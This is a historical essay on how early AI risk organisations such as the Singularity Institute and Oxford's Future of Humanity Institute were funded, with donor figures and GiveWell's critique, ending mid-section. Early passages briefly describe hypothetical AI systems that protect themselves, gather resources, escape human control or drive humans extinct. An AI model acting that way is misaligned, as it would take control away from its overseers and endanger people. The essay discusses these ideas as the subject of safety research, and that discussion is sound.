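# Did early AI risk advocates have any realistic alternative to wealthy technologists as backers?

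## The claim that nobody else would pay

AI risk is the danger that highly capable artificial intelligence escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The British mathematician I. J. Good raised the possibility in 1965, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He was describing what people now call an intelligence explosion, the hypothesis that machines able to improve their own design would quickly far surpass human intelligence. A few people began to argue publicly for work on the problem in 2000, and until about 2014 they relied largely on money from technology entrepreneurs. Their defenders' standard explanation is that nobody else would pay.

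The two central organisations in this effort were the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, its founders first meant to build a "Friendly" self-improving AI themselves, and only later aimed to reduce the danger from unfriendly ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes the institute's remit as humanity's big-picture questions, which included superintelligent AI. Many of these early advocates came out of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan. Their best-known donors were Peter Thiel,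 a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Thiel supplied between a third and a half of the Singularity Institute's income in one year, according to figures its staff gave GiveWell (2011), an American charity evaluator.

The fear is that an AI could harm people without hating them. In 2003 Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If competent enough, it would turn everything within reach into paperclips, because its goal gives it no reason to stop. Steve Omohundro argued more generally in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. In April 2026, Tallinn said on Manifold, physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that an AI that can build its own infrastructure and make its own improvements no longer needs humans, and that humans have themselves driven plenty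 of other species extinct.

AI ethics researchers study the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuse and the concentration of corporate power. Open hostility between many of them and the AI risk community became visible from about 2016 and sharp from 2021. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher and historian Émile Torres accused the movement to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as broadly capable as a person, of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. That accusation is easier to believe when technology founders pay for the safety work. But if nobody else would have paid, the advocates' choice of donors is weak evidence about their motives, so it matters whether that claim is true.

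### Three claims in one

The claim, in testable form, is that between 2000 and about 2014 only wealthy technologists would have paid for work on AI risk. It combines three assertions: universities were closed to the subject, government funders were closed to it, and the public did not care. Any one of these could be false while the other two are true. A research council might pay for a topic that no philosophy department will hire for, and voters might worry about robots even if professors and officials do not take them seriously. Since the defence needs all three assertions, disproving one would refute it as a general statement, though it would not show that every advocate had another possible backer.

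A funder who refused an application was "closed" in a strong sense. People who were there tend not to distinguish such funders from those nobody asked, or those who would have said yes if advocates had given up some time and prestige.

Tallinn gave the closest thing to a first-hand statement of the whole claim in *Jaan Tallinn*, a spring 2020 episode of Manifold. He recalled that one of his first meetings after taking up the cause was with Thiel. (The meeting was probably in 2009 or soon after, since Tallinn met Yudkowsky that year.) Recruiting wealthy people was high on his list of plans, because "nobody seems to be paying attention to that". Thiel told him it would not work. Tallinn said he went on to talk to "about a thousand billionaires or so", with very little success. Elon Musk and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz did become interested, but independently of him.

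This is a memory from about a decade later, and it supports a narrower claim than the standard defence, which is that rich technologists mostly would not pay either. Tech-elite patronage, meaning dependence on money, introductions and prestige from wealthy founders of and investors in technology companies, rested in these years on a handful of unusual individuals. The story also suggests where the effort went. Even if the true number was a few hundred conversations, that is a serious attempt to win over rich technologists, and it is unclear whether anyone tried even a tenth as hard with research councils or foundations.

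The evidence on universities is better, because people argued about them at the time. In the summer of 2010 a user called Roko posted *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had started the year before. In the comments a sceptic asked why the Singularity Institute needed to exist. The sceptic said Yudkowsky could do his research alongside a day job or join a university, as Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson had. Yudkowsky replied that he could not have written what he did while holding a second job. His reply did not address the suggestion that he join a university.

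Another commenter described how academic incentives worked against research on advanced AI. Philosophers accepted Bostrom's work on anthropic reasoning (reasoning from the fact of one's own existence), but his work on superintelligence was far from the best way to build a career in philosophy. Economists gave Hanson no career credit for his papers on machine intelligence. Machine ethics, which tries to build moral reasoning into computers and robots, was growing, but scholars in the field helped their careers more by writing about Predator drones than about extinction. Private donations let the Future of Humanity Institute choose its own topics instead of following "the latest grant fad", although the commenter acknowledged that grants had "also played important roles" there.

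By that careful account, academics could work on AI risk and some did, but it hurt their job prospects and standing, especially if they didn't have tenure. Others in the thread thought even this was overstated. One pointed out that tenure exists to let people study more or less what they please, and that an academic can easily spend a year on background reading. Someone else raised a different objection, that a university might make you publish your work on AGI, which could be dangerous. That would be a reason to avoid universities even if they welcomed the work.

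Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director of the Singularity Institute in late 2011, changed his mind earlier that year about whether it should publish in mainstream journals. In March, before he was an intern there, he wrote that it should, partly because some donors would then take it more seriously. By April he had moved to the Bay Area and come to disagree. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he gave four reasons: more people read blog posts and preprints than journals; much of an author's time goes into adjustments after the core ideas are written up; publication takes between four months and two years; and authors have to get past reviewer bias and "the normal aversion to stuff that sounds weird".

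Only the last of these drawbacks has anything to do with academics rejecting the subject. Every researcher faces the others, including Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford, whose journal publications Muehlhauser praised in the same talk. The Singularity Institute's choice was defensible if you think the world may have little time, since a two-year delay is then a real loss. Muehlhauser's account is decent evidence that the institute chose not to pursue academic publishing because of these drawbacks, but weak evidence that academia would have rejected it.

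There is less first-hand testimony about government funders. In an undated interview reported in Matthews's *AI Will Kill 90% of Humans by 2045 Unless We Act Now*, Bostrom remembered alignment (the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend) as once "a fringe occupation of a few people in academia". He compared its earlier position to that of moral concern for digital minds today, a subject he thinks top-level policymakers have barely noticed. That seems right as a description of neglect, but it doesn't show that agencies refused to fund the work, since they may never have received a proposal. *AI safety orgs should apply for government grants*, a later forum post, blames paperwork for the lack of applications. It reports that applicants fill out 70-page forms in teams of twelve, that Australian researchers in one study spent an average of 34 working days on a proposal, and that private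 donors to AI safety ask for much less. The post concerns a period when the subject was already respectable, so it cannot show what would have happened in 2005. It does show that when private money is easier to get, people may never find out whether public money is available.

At least one person proposed appealing to the public. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison called for "a broad political movement" to regulate the motives of intelligent machines. He submitted the paper to a symposium on machine ethics under the AAAI, the main professional society for AI research. He worried partly about equality, because he thought the social contract rests on a rough balance of intelligence, which machines far cleverer than most people would end. A year earlier, the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had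 discussed the dangers of AGI at some length in a book on catastrophes, apparently without drawing on Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

So people with ordinary professional positions could raise the question in public, but that doesn't show anyone would have paid them to do it. Hibbard worked at a space science centre, and a call for a movement isn't evidence that people were ready to join or fund one.

### Necessity, strategy or kinship

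People who look back on this history disagree about how to interpret it, as well as about who was willing to pay. Tallinn's recollection fits the view that advocates had to rely on wealthy patrons. On this account, AI risk was a strange question with no established field behind it, so it had no natural reviewers. Members of a grant panel have to agree with each other and justify their choices, while a rich donor only has to be convinced. On this view, such a cause gets its first money from eccentric individuals or not at all, and what those donors did for a living is mostly a coincidence.

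Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst who was in touch with the advocates in those years, thinks they had a choice and made a bad one. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), he writes that they "convinced software entrepreneurs that AI is the key to the future" and thereby set off the progress they feared. When ambitious founders hear that superhuman AI is achievable and immensely powerful, some of them will want to build it. Thiel, a donor to the Singularity Institute, met a founder of the AI company DeepMind at one of the institute's events and became the company's first investor. Tallinn also invested early. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leaders of the community in 2013, one of them the head of MIRI, why publicity would help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. Both knew the argument and thought that outcome plausible, but neither argued that the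 benefits were larger.

That last part is one man's memory of private conversations twelve years earlier. But Tallinn's own account somewhat supports the general point. On Manifold, he said he was fascinated by the discussions at DeepMind, but mentally subtracted years from the time left whenever its researchers invented something.

Landau-Taylor does not name another backer. He objects to whom the advocates persuaded, not necessarily to who funded them, since it is possible to accept a founder's cheque without talking the founder into starting an AI company. He is also wary of the most obvious substitute, the US government. He thinks that if it came to believe in superintelligence, it would develop it for military purposes, much as it has with other powerful technologies, and he calls the current lobbying of Washington the same mistake. Someone who accepts all of this might conclude that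 the advocates should have kept quieter, and still think that no better source of money was available.

Gebru and Torres call the outlook behind the race to AGI TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, uses their paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as the starting point for explaining how AGI became a dominant goal in the field. They trace that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. Their thesis implies that advocates and patrons came from the same transhumanist milieu and wanted much the same future. On that view, "alternative" is the wrong word, because the advocates were never a group of independent scholars who looked for sponsors and reluctantly settled for Thiel.

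Torres's 2024 Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* gives some of the history. Yudkowsky's mailing list SL4, which dates from 2001, advertised "advanced topics in transhumanism and the Singularity", including strategies for accelerating the Singularity. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, contributed to the list. In 2006 Yudkowsky, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil founded an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. Legg and his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis both spoke there in 2010.

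The overlap is real. Even the *Timeline of AI safety*, a plain chronology rather than a critique, describes AI safety work before 2013 as closely tied to transhumanism. It is less clear that the acronym explains much. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label tells us anything. Tallinn does not fit easily with a strong version of the thesis. He came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 or 2008 while looking for something to do after Skype, and sent a cold email, so he read the arguments before he knew their author. His failure to persuade the other billionaires suggests that being rich did little to make people share the outlook.

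More importantly, a common background cannot settle whether other funders existed. Even if Yudkowsky and Thiel would have found each other in any case, a research council might or might not have been willing to pay. The shared-milieu thesis does predict that the advocates would hardly have looked elsewhere, and the record of each funding route can show whether they did.

### What counts as a realistic alternative

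It is easy to find a large pot of money from 2006 and declare that the advocates should have asked for some of it. To count as a realistic alternative, a backer has to have existed at the time and been willing to take on the question, on terms that left it intact, from people with the advocates' credentials. That gives four things to ask about every route:

1. Did anyone pay for comparable work?
2. Would that backer have accepted this question?
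3. On what terms?
4. Could these particular people have qualified?

Machine ethics shows why the second question is separate from the first. In *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) observed that the field typically dealt with machines more autonomous than existing ones but less autonomous than humans, which designers would develop step by step within a human society. They thought these assumptions reasonable for the near future but noted that they might not hold for machines at or above human level. A funder could therefore give generously to machine ethics and have no interest in an intelligence explosion. A grant's terms can also make it unsuitable. A grant that requires open publication is less useful to someone who thinks the results are dangerous, and one that pays only for work on existing robots doesn't fund research on the risks of more advanced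 machines.

People forget the fourth question. Imagine a research council that in 2006 offers three-year grants on the ethics of autonomous machines. The official in charge reads a proposal on keeping superhuman AI under control and likes it. The council will pay full salaries, let the applicants hold back dangerous results and leave the research question alone. So the backer exists, accepts the question and offers excellent terms, but its rules require the lead applicant to hold a doctorate and a university post. The proposal comes from a self-taught essayist at a small charity, so it fails on eligibility before any reviewer sees it.

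For the essayist, turning to a rich donor is then a forced choice, meaning that he had no realistic alternative when he made it. A philosopher with a doctorate and an Oxford post could realistically have won the grant with the same pages. For that philosopher, taking a donor's money instead would have been an open choice, meaning one made when at least one realistic alternative existed. The essayist might also have looked for a professor to lead the bid, in which case the rule made the grant harder to get but did not exclude him, so it matters whether he tried.

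Whether an institute could have won grants also depends on the date, because its credentials are partly the result of its own earlier choices. "We don't need you to have a Ph.D.," Muehlhauser told potential recruits in 2011, and he had himself gone from first contact with the Singularity Institute to running it within nine months. Hiring this way is a sensible way to find talent that universities overlook, but an institute may then be unable to qualify for a grant in 2011 because of whom it chose to hire, and what it chose not to publish, several years before.

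## The Singularity Institute and its donors, 2000 to 2013

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was tiny for its first five years. Brandon Reinhart went through its tax filings for 2002 to 2009 when he was deciding whether to donate, and his *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) reports that it had about $32,000 at the end of 2004. In the early years the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants. Because he was also an officer, it declared on the forms that no public donations went into these grants. So somebody funded them privately, presumably his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins.

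Ordinary donors could give from April 2001, when the institute became a tax-exempt charity. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky invited gifts by cheque, credit card or PayPal, more than four years before PayPal's co-founder started giving. He described the work as analysing "seed AI", which is AI designed to understand and rewrite itself, and goals that would keep such a system benevolent. The institute also began developing Flare, a programming language meant to help build superhuman AI, but cancelled it in 2003. That spring Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers with a book on rationality. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the wiki chronology that records these episodes, gives no sign that anyone was looking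 for research grants.

### Thiel, Tallinn and the others

Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. In December 2005 Thiel offered to match other people's donations up to $100,000. The institute had claimed the full match by 19 February 2006, and Thiel joined its board of advisors six days before the offer's deadline. In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford.

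Thiel's matching gift is also evidence of support from other donors. To receive his $100,000, the institute had to raise another $100,000 in two months, and it did so three years before LessWrong existed.

Reinhart describes the institute's donations in 2007 as largely composed of three gifts: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert F. Zahra Jr and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Together they gave $323,000, of which Thiel's share was 39%. The institute's total revenue was $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009, according to *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (Kaj Sotala, 2011), so the three gifts equaled about three quarters of the next year's revenue. Reinhart had expected to find a broad base of futurism enthusiasts giving small sums, and wrote that he "must have been out to lunch" when he made that guess.

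Tallinn began backing the institute at the end of 2010, when he and Edwin Evans, a technology entrepreneur, promised to match up to $125,000 of other people's donations between 21 December and 20 January. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in its database of charities' tax filings, lists the totals from that year on.

| Year | Total revenue | Donations | Programme income (mainly the Summit) | Spending |
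|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $702,093 |

(The totals for 2012 and 2013 also include more than $330,000 a year from sales of assets.)

### Could small donors have paid for it?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. They put its costs at about $500,000 a year and its income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. The institute's tax filing for 2010 reported considerably more income than this rough estimate. If Thiel gave the $250,000 within calendar 2010, which the staff did not specify, he supplied 33% of that year's donations and 27% of its revenue, compared with 36% to 50% of income by the staff's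 figures.

Donors other than Thiel gave about $506,000 in 2010. The Summit roughly paid for itself, so subtracting its $159,000 in income from the institute's total spending leaves about $486,000 in other costs. By this arithmetic, the institute could have roughly broken even that year without Thiel's money.

Some of the other donors were rich technologists too. If Tallinn and Evans paid their full $125,000 before the end of 2010, everyone else gave about $381,000 that year, a little under four fifths of what the institute needed. If part of the $125,000 arrived in January, everyone else gave more. Some of the others' money may have come in large gifts, though, and some people probably gave only because Tallinn and Evans were matching them or because Thiel's name reassured them. Even so, the remaining $105,000 was a manageable shortfall. The institute's programme for visiting fellows cost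 about $15,000 a month, although closing it would have saved less than that, because the staff said it nearly paid for itself through the donations it brought in.

MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a total of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation. Thiel's support ran from 2006 to 2015, so that averages roughly $160,000 a year, or about a third of a $500,000 budget. Tallinn's total is almost identical at $1,631,447, though much of it came after 2013. MIRI counts 4,813 contributors up to April 2026, but it gives amounts only for people who donated at least $5,000 and wanted recognition, so the count doesn't show how much the small donors gave, or when. Zahra and the Atkinses are not on the list.

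Two later fundraisers in Timelines' chronology provide better evidence. MIRI raised $951,817 from 348 donors in 2018 and $601,120 from about 260 in 2019. The 2019 average was around $2,300, and at that rate some 215 people could cover $500,000. A famine charity would not call these donors small. They sound more like programmers who give away a few per cent of a good salary, but relying on them is still very different from depending on a billionaire.

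It is harder to judge whether the institute could have found 215 such people in 2010. LessWrong had received more than a million unique visitors by the end of that year, yet in spring 2011 Louie Helm, who was coordinating volunteer fundraisers, reported that the institute's charity page on Facebook had stalled at $9,606. Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel he began publishing free online in February 2010, was a better source of donors, and several of the larger ones first came across the institute through it. I think a serious small-donor campaign in 2010 would probably have supported a somewhat smaller institute, with perhaps four or five salaries. In 2006 it would probably have supported two.

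### Ordinary foundations and public agencies

Neither Timelines' chronology nor Reinhart's study mentions the institute applying to a research council, public agency or conventional foundation before 2014, or being refused by one. Failed applications rarely appear in public chronologies, so this is only weak evidence that the institute never applied. In April 2011 a LessWrong user who was not yet a donor proposed grant writing as an easy first step. Volunteers would find out which grants existed, learn to write applications and apply. The suggestion is consistent with the institute not having applied before, though an outsider might not have known about earlier attempts.

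The institute got some outside support through an organised programme with an application process. In 2008 Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to write open-source software, funded 11 interns on OpenCog, a project the institute had helped to start. But the programme belonged to a technology company, and OpenCog's aim was to build AGI.

A foundation officer who looked the institute up in 2005 would have had several reasons to hesitate, beginning with its purpose. Until 2006 it stated on its tax forms that it would "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and it had a handful of staff to do so. It could have changed this wording sooner, as it later did. In 2007 it added support for a research community, in 2010 it promised to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and in 2013 it promised to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact,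 and to build such a system only if necessary. But the early wording was sincere, and giving up its founding plan in 2001 to please funders would have made the institute a different organization.

The institute also had little academic standing. Sotala found 15 of its papers from 2008 to 2010. One had a single citation and the rest had none, though some had been out for less than a year. The Future of Humanity Institute, with a broadly similar budget and about as many salaried people, highlighted 22 journal articles from the same period. A Singularity Institute staff member replied in the comments that independence let it do "weird things that are nevertheless quite effective", such as LessWrong and Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality. That is a fair description of what the institute got in exchange for academic standing, but it chose that exchange, since nobody prevented it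 from hiring people who wanted to write for journals.

The Singularity Summit brought the institute attention, but it also tied the institute to Kurzweil and to the word "singularity". *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007) offered tickets at $50, far below the usual price of such an event, because the institute wanted a large audience for an issue it considered important. (Reinhart writes that the Summit was free until 2008, which this invitation contradicts.) The staff member who defended the institute's weirdness credited the Summit with drawing in the philosopher David Chalmers, who later contributed academic work on the subject. However, someone who began following the institute in 2006 recalls, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, taking its ideas more seriously than Kurzweil's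 and still feeling embarrassed to mention it. If sympathisers were embarrassed, a cautious grant officer probably would have been too.

In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that insiders had stolen $118,803 from the institute, about 19% of that year's revenue. The institute made her its chief compliance officer the next month. It also pressed criminal charges, and board members began to review the bank transactions every month. These were sensible repairs, but any foundation doing routine checks in 2010 would have balked at the loss in the accounts.

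### GiveWell's refusal

The best-documented refusal came from GiveWell, an evaluator that took the question seriously. Readers had asked it several times for an opinion on the institute before it published *Singularity Summit* (2010) that June. The author knew the subject only from two blogs and a conversation with Michael Vassar, the institute's president, but was interested in a community with so many people who thought critically about how to do the most good.

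In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky accepted that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that building a friendly one first would be astronomically beneficial, but he doubted the institute's team. He saw no patents or commercially viable inventions, and its publications were in philosophy, whose relevance he questioned. He observed that many impressive people spoke at the Summit, but few endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out.

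In reply, the staff named Thiel and Tallinn. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had found none. Karnofsky had not known about Tallinn, and said that a conversation with him might change his mind. The institute could therefore use its rich donors as referees as well as funders, which may help explain why its staff did not feel the lack of academic referees more sharply.

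Karnofsky also wanted the institute to sell something. He argued that if its people had rare insight into AGI, they should be able to produce innovations in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation, which would bring in money and prestige and hold them accountable to something other than their own intuitions. The staff thought that releasing knowledge generally useful for building AGI could be dangerous. In hindsight their concern looks justified, at least for translation, because the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, came out of research on machine translation.

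The institute was not asking GiveWell for anything. Its staff had no immediate plans for more funding, although they thought a project to build a friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. This bears on the claim that nobody else would fund the institute, because an organization that covers its costs has little reason to spend months on applications and can go for years without learning what other funders would have said.

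Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) took up the argument by phone and email that May, and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, joined the call. Tallinn admitted that he knew little of the institute's research output. He valued it for having pointed out the problem. He put the chance of death from an AGI disaster in double digits, which made him think like a terminally ill patient who will try anything. He also thought the institute had enough money for its work at the time. Amodei worried that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that the concepts might not apply at all to whatever people eventually built.

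Much of the correspondence was about whether a very capable AI has to act in the world. Karnofsky imagined one that works like Google Maps. The user gives it a goal, it reports a plan and the likely results, and the user decides what to do. Such a system might become superhuman overnight, as computers did at arithmetic, without rewriting its own code. Tallinn replied that if the system could predict the effects of changing itself and made the changes, the result would be the familiar intelligence explosion. If it held back, someone could still connect a trivial program that kept asking it for the best next action and carried out the answers, which would turn the adviser into an agent. Karnofsky agreed that the system would be enormously dangerous, mostly because a person could use it to seize power, but he did not see how research on friendliness would help with that. Tallinn conceded that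 the research probably would not help much once such a system existed, but he thought it could make it more likely that someone built a friendly AI first.

On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He had taken the trouble to understand the research programme he was objecting to. LessWrong readers, who were largely the institute's own audience, have given the critique 323 points and the July reply 71 points, according to the scores listed beneath Reinhart's study.

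Some of the repairs had begun by then under Muehlhauser, whom Timelines' chronology credits with making the institute more professional and improving its reputation with donors. The institute held its first workshop on the mathematics of self-referential reasoning in November 2012 and five more by the end of 2013. It sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, in December 2012, changed its name the following month, and announced in April 2013 that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on mathematical research. In October its staff met Karnofsky and Amodei again to discuss strategy. (Karnofsky's later organisation, Open Philanthropy, began to fund MIRI in 2016.)

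The accounts suggest that the institute could have afforded these changes earlier. Between 2012 and 2013 its programme income fell from $295,086 to almost nothing and its spending dropped by nearly half, but donations rose by about a third. Donors evidently did not need an annual conference to keep giving, though earlier conferences may have recruited some of them.

### DeepMind and the 2013 warning

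The Summit did harm beyond embarrassment, because it was probably where Thiel met the DeepMind founder whose company he later backed. Landau-Taylor tells that story second-hand and does not name the event, but Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Summit in August 2010.

It is unclear how much difference this made. Founders as able as Hassabis and Legg might well have found other investors, perhaps some months later and on worse terms. The meeting also didn't depend on Thiel's donations, because an institute funded by small gifts could have held the same conference and invited the same people. In practice, though, the money and the conference came from the same circle. Thiel had helped found the Summit, and Reinhart thought its visibility and networking would help the institute raise money later.

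The institute was also much more careful to avoid speeding up AGI through its own discoveries than through the people it brought together. It avoided patents and products for fear of helping people build AGI, yet it had paid to start OpenCog, and Ben Goertzel organised conferences on building AGI in 2008 and 2009 while he was its director of research. In 2011 its staff told GiveWell, as a small sign of outside validation, that a friend of the community had joined Google's AGI team.

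Landau-Taylor adds that when he raised this problem with the community's leaders in 2013, his view was neither new nor surprising, and plenty of people predicted the same thing. In hindsight, he finds one flaw in the argument. He and others had imagined a race against foreign governments, like the Space Race, but the race turned out to be commercial competition between American companies. By 2013 the warning was too late to affect DeepMind. The institute had already sold the Summit and was cutting back its outreach, which seems to have had more to do with research than with fear of a race. The institute would have needed to act on such a warning before August 2010, and if the argument was as familiar as Landau-Taylor remembers, it could have thought of the argument by then.

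### Which backers were realistic?

Small and middling donors satisfy all four conditions for a realistic alternative. They were already paying for this work, they accepted the question, there is no sign that they attached conditions, and they did not ask for doctorates. The only problem was the amount they gave. In early 2011 the institute's four full-time employees together cost about $226,000 a year, and in 2010 donors other than Thiel, Tallinn and Evans gave, by the arithmetic above, $381,000 or more. So by 2010 an institute of that size could choose whether to rely on rich technologists. In 2006 an institute that wanted to grow probably had to rely on them, though the $100,000 that other donors gave to claim Thiel's match would have paid for one or two people.

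Even with these donors, the institute would still have depended partly on the technology world. Nine of the twelve largest contributors listed in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* made their names or their money in software, internet companies or cryptocurrency, and the LessWrong readers who gave $2,000 were often programmers. But a few hundred programmers couldn't provide a start-up with its first investor, as Thiel could by investing himself.

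GiveWell accepted AI risk as a legitimate question but declined to back the people at the institute. Its terms would also have been awkward, since Karnofsky wanted commercial or technical achievements that the staff considered risky to pursue. GiveWell was not a realistic alternative for the institute as it stood in 2011 or 2012, mostly because of the institute's own record over the previous decade.

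Public agencies and conventional foundations are the hardest to judge, because the institute seems never to have applied to them. If it had applied alone, it would probably have been rejected for lack of credentials, even though its papers on machine ethics show that it could write for an academic audience. Its chances would have been better with a professor as lead applicant, and by the end of 2009 Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, was an obvious person to approach. That December he and Peter Norvig of Google published a new edition of the standard AI textbook, which discussed friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky. There is no sign that the institute asked Russell or any other professor to lead a grant application.

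## The Future of Humanity Institute and the university route, 2005 to 2014

By 2003 Nick Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, so he did not need a professor to lead an application for him. The journalist Tom Ough (2025) writes in *The Misfit Prodigy* that another young philosopher, Julian Savulescu, told Bostrom that a rich man named James Martin was planning to pay for future-minded research at Oxford. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, he also sat next to Martin at a dinner, and Martin was "blown away". Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when, and says there was no single turning point.

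In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, to set up what is now the Oxford Martin School. *Dr James Martin*, an obituary (Williamson, 2013), instead gives £60 million in 2004 and another £30 million later. By 2008 the school had ten institutes, working on subjects such as ageing, migration and infectious disease. Bostrom's first grant paid for a few people for three years. Even with extensions, it came to £1.3 million by 2012, less than 2% of £70 million.

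Martin made his name by explaining computers. For 25 years he sold more books on computing than any other author, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin, 1933* (2013), and he wrote 104 books. His company grew into a leading global IT services firm, according to the entry *James Martin* in LittleSis, a database of powerful people. He told Newman (2010), in *Gods in the machines to usher in new age of leisure*, that he believed in the technological "singularity", meaning an intelligence explosion. He also expected the gap between rich and poor to widen and corporations to become richer and more powerful than countries, and AI ethics researchers have similar worries today.

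The university institute, like the Singularity Institute, began with a wealthy technologist who took the intelligence explosion seriously. Martin also argued for the institute in person when he visited Oxford. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who joined in January 2006, doubts that the institute could have begun any other way. Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that the institute started with none of these.

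Unlike Thiel, Martin gave through a university, which oversaw the institute he funded. Philosophy faculty staff interviewed Sandberg before he got the job, and the university reviewed the institute's work. Ian Goldin, the school's director, wanted each institute to be able to explain how its research could change the world.

### Whose money was it?

Sandberg lists the institute's main sources of money up to 2016, before large grants began to arrive from newer funders.

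| Source | Amount | Years | Share of listed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, founding grant and extensions | £1.3m | 2006–2012 | 30% |
| Martin School, future technology programme | £1.2m | 2012–2014 | 27% |
| One private donor, supplementing that programme | £225,000 | 2012–2014 | 5% |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9m | 2013–2016 | 21% |
| Other private donors | £760,000 | before 2016 | 17% |

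He puts the shares at 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The sums roughly match these shares, whether the £225,000 is counted separately from the £760,000, as in the table, or as part of it.

A university handed out most of the money, since the Martin School belongs to Oxford and ran its own research grant programme. A technologist probably earned most of it originally, but that depends on the second Martin School grant. In 2009 Martin had offered Oxford up to $50 million more if other donors matched it. By April 2010 charities, companies and individuals such as the financier George Soros had done so, and Newman reports that the resulting $100 million would pay for 19 new projects. If that pool funded the future technology programme, which started in 2011, only about half of the programme's grant was Martin's. His money would then make up around 43% of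 the listed total, compared with 57% if he funded both grants in full. Sandberg doesn't name the private donors, but if they were all technologists too, the technologists' share could be as high as 79%.

The school's share was even larger in the years up to 2014, because Amlin's contract started only in 2013. If Amlin paid in equal yearly instalments, the school had supplied at least about 64% of the listed money by the end of 2014. Individual donors mattered much less than they did at the Singularity Institute. The £760,000 was worth roughly $1.2 million, while Thiel alone gave the Singularity Institute $1.6 million over a similar period.

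When Open Philanthropy (2017) explained a grant of its own, it wrote of the institute that "the bulk of its funding is from academic grants", but Sandberg's list for 2005 to 2016 contains no outside academic grants.

Timing is part of the explanation, because Open Philanthropy was describing the institute in early 2017, when it spent about £1 million a year. By then the Martin School and Amlin had stopped paying, and the other funders were the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust, the Future of Life Institute and several individuals. Researchers won some of this money from private sources through grant competitions, so "academic" may describe how they got it better than where it came from.

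But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Sandberg's list also leaves out the European Union grant that paid for the institute's first major project, ENHANCE. His split therefore probably covers money for the institute as a whole and excludes grants for particular projects. CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, doesn't list how much of the ENHANCE grant went to Oxford. The missing grants would have to total between £600,000 and £850,000 to bring the Martin School's share for the whole period below half, and the large grants that began in 2015 would be enough. ENHANCE is the only outside academic grant Sandberg mentions for the years before 2015, so he is probably right that the institute relied mainly on Martin School money during the period when the early advocates had to find backers.

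### What academic money cost

The ENHANCE project ran from 2006 to 2008 and had a coordinator in Bristol. The EU had called for ethical research on technologies that increase human mental and physical capacities. The project covered cognition, mood, sport and life extension, and the Oxford team took cognition. Sandberg recalls the team trying to produce the required "deliverables" while keeping a protected space for the questions they really cared about. In the institute's first few years, human enhancement was one of its main subjects, and AI was not yet a core part of its academic research.

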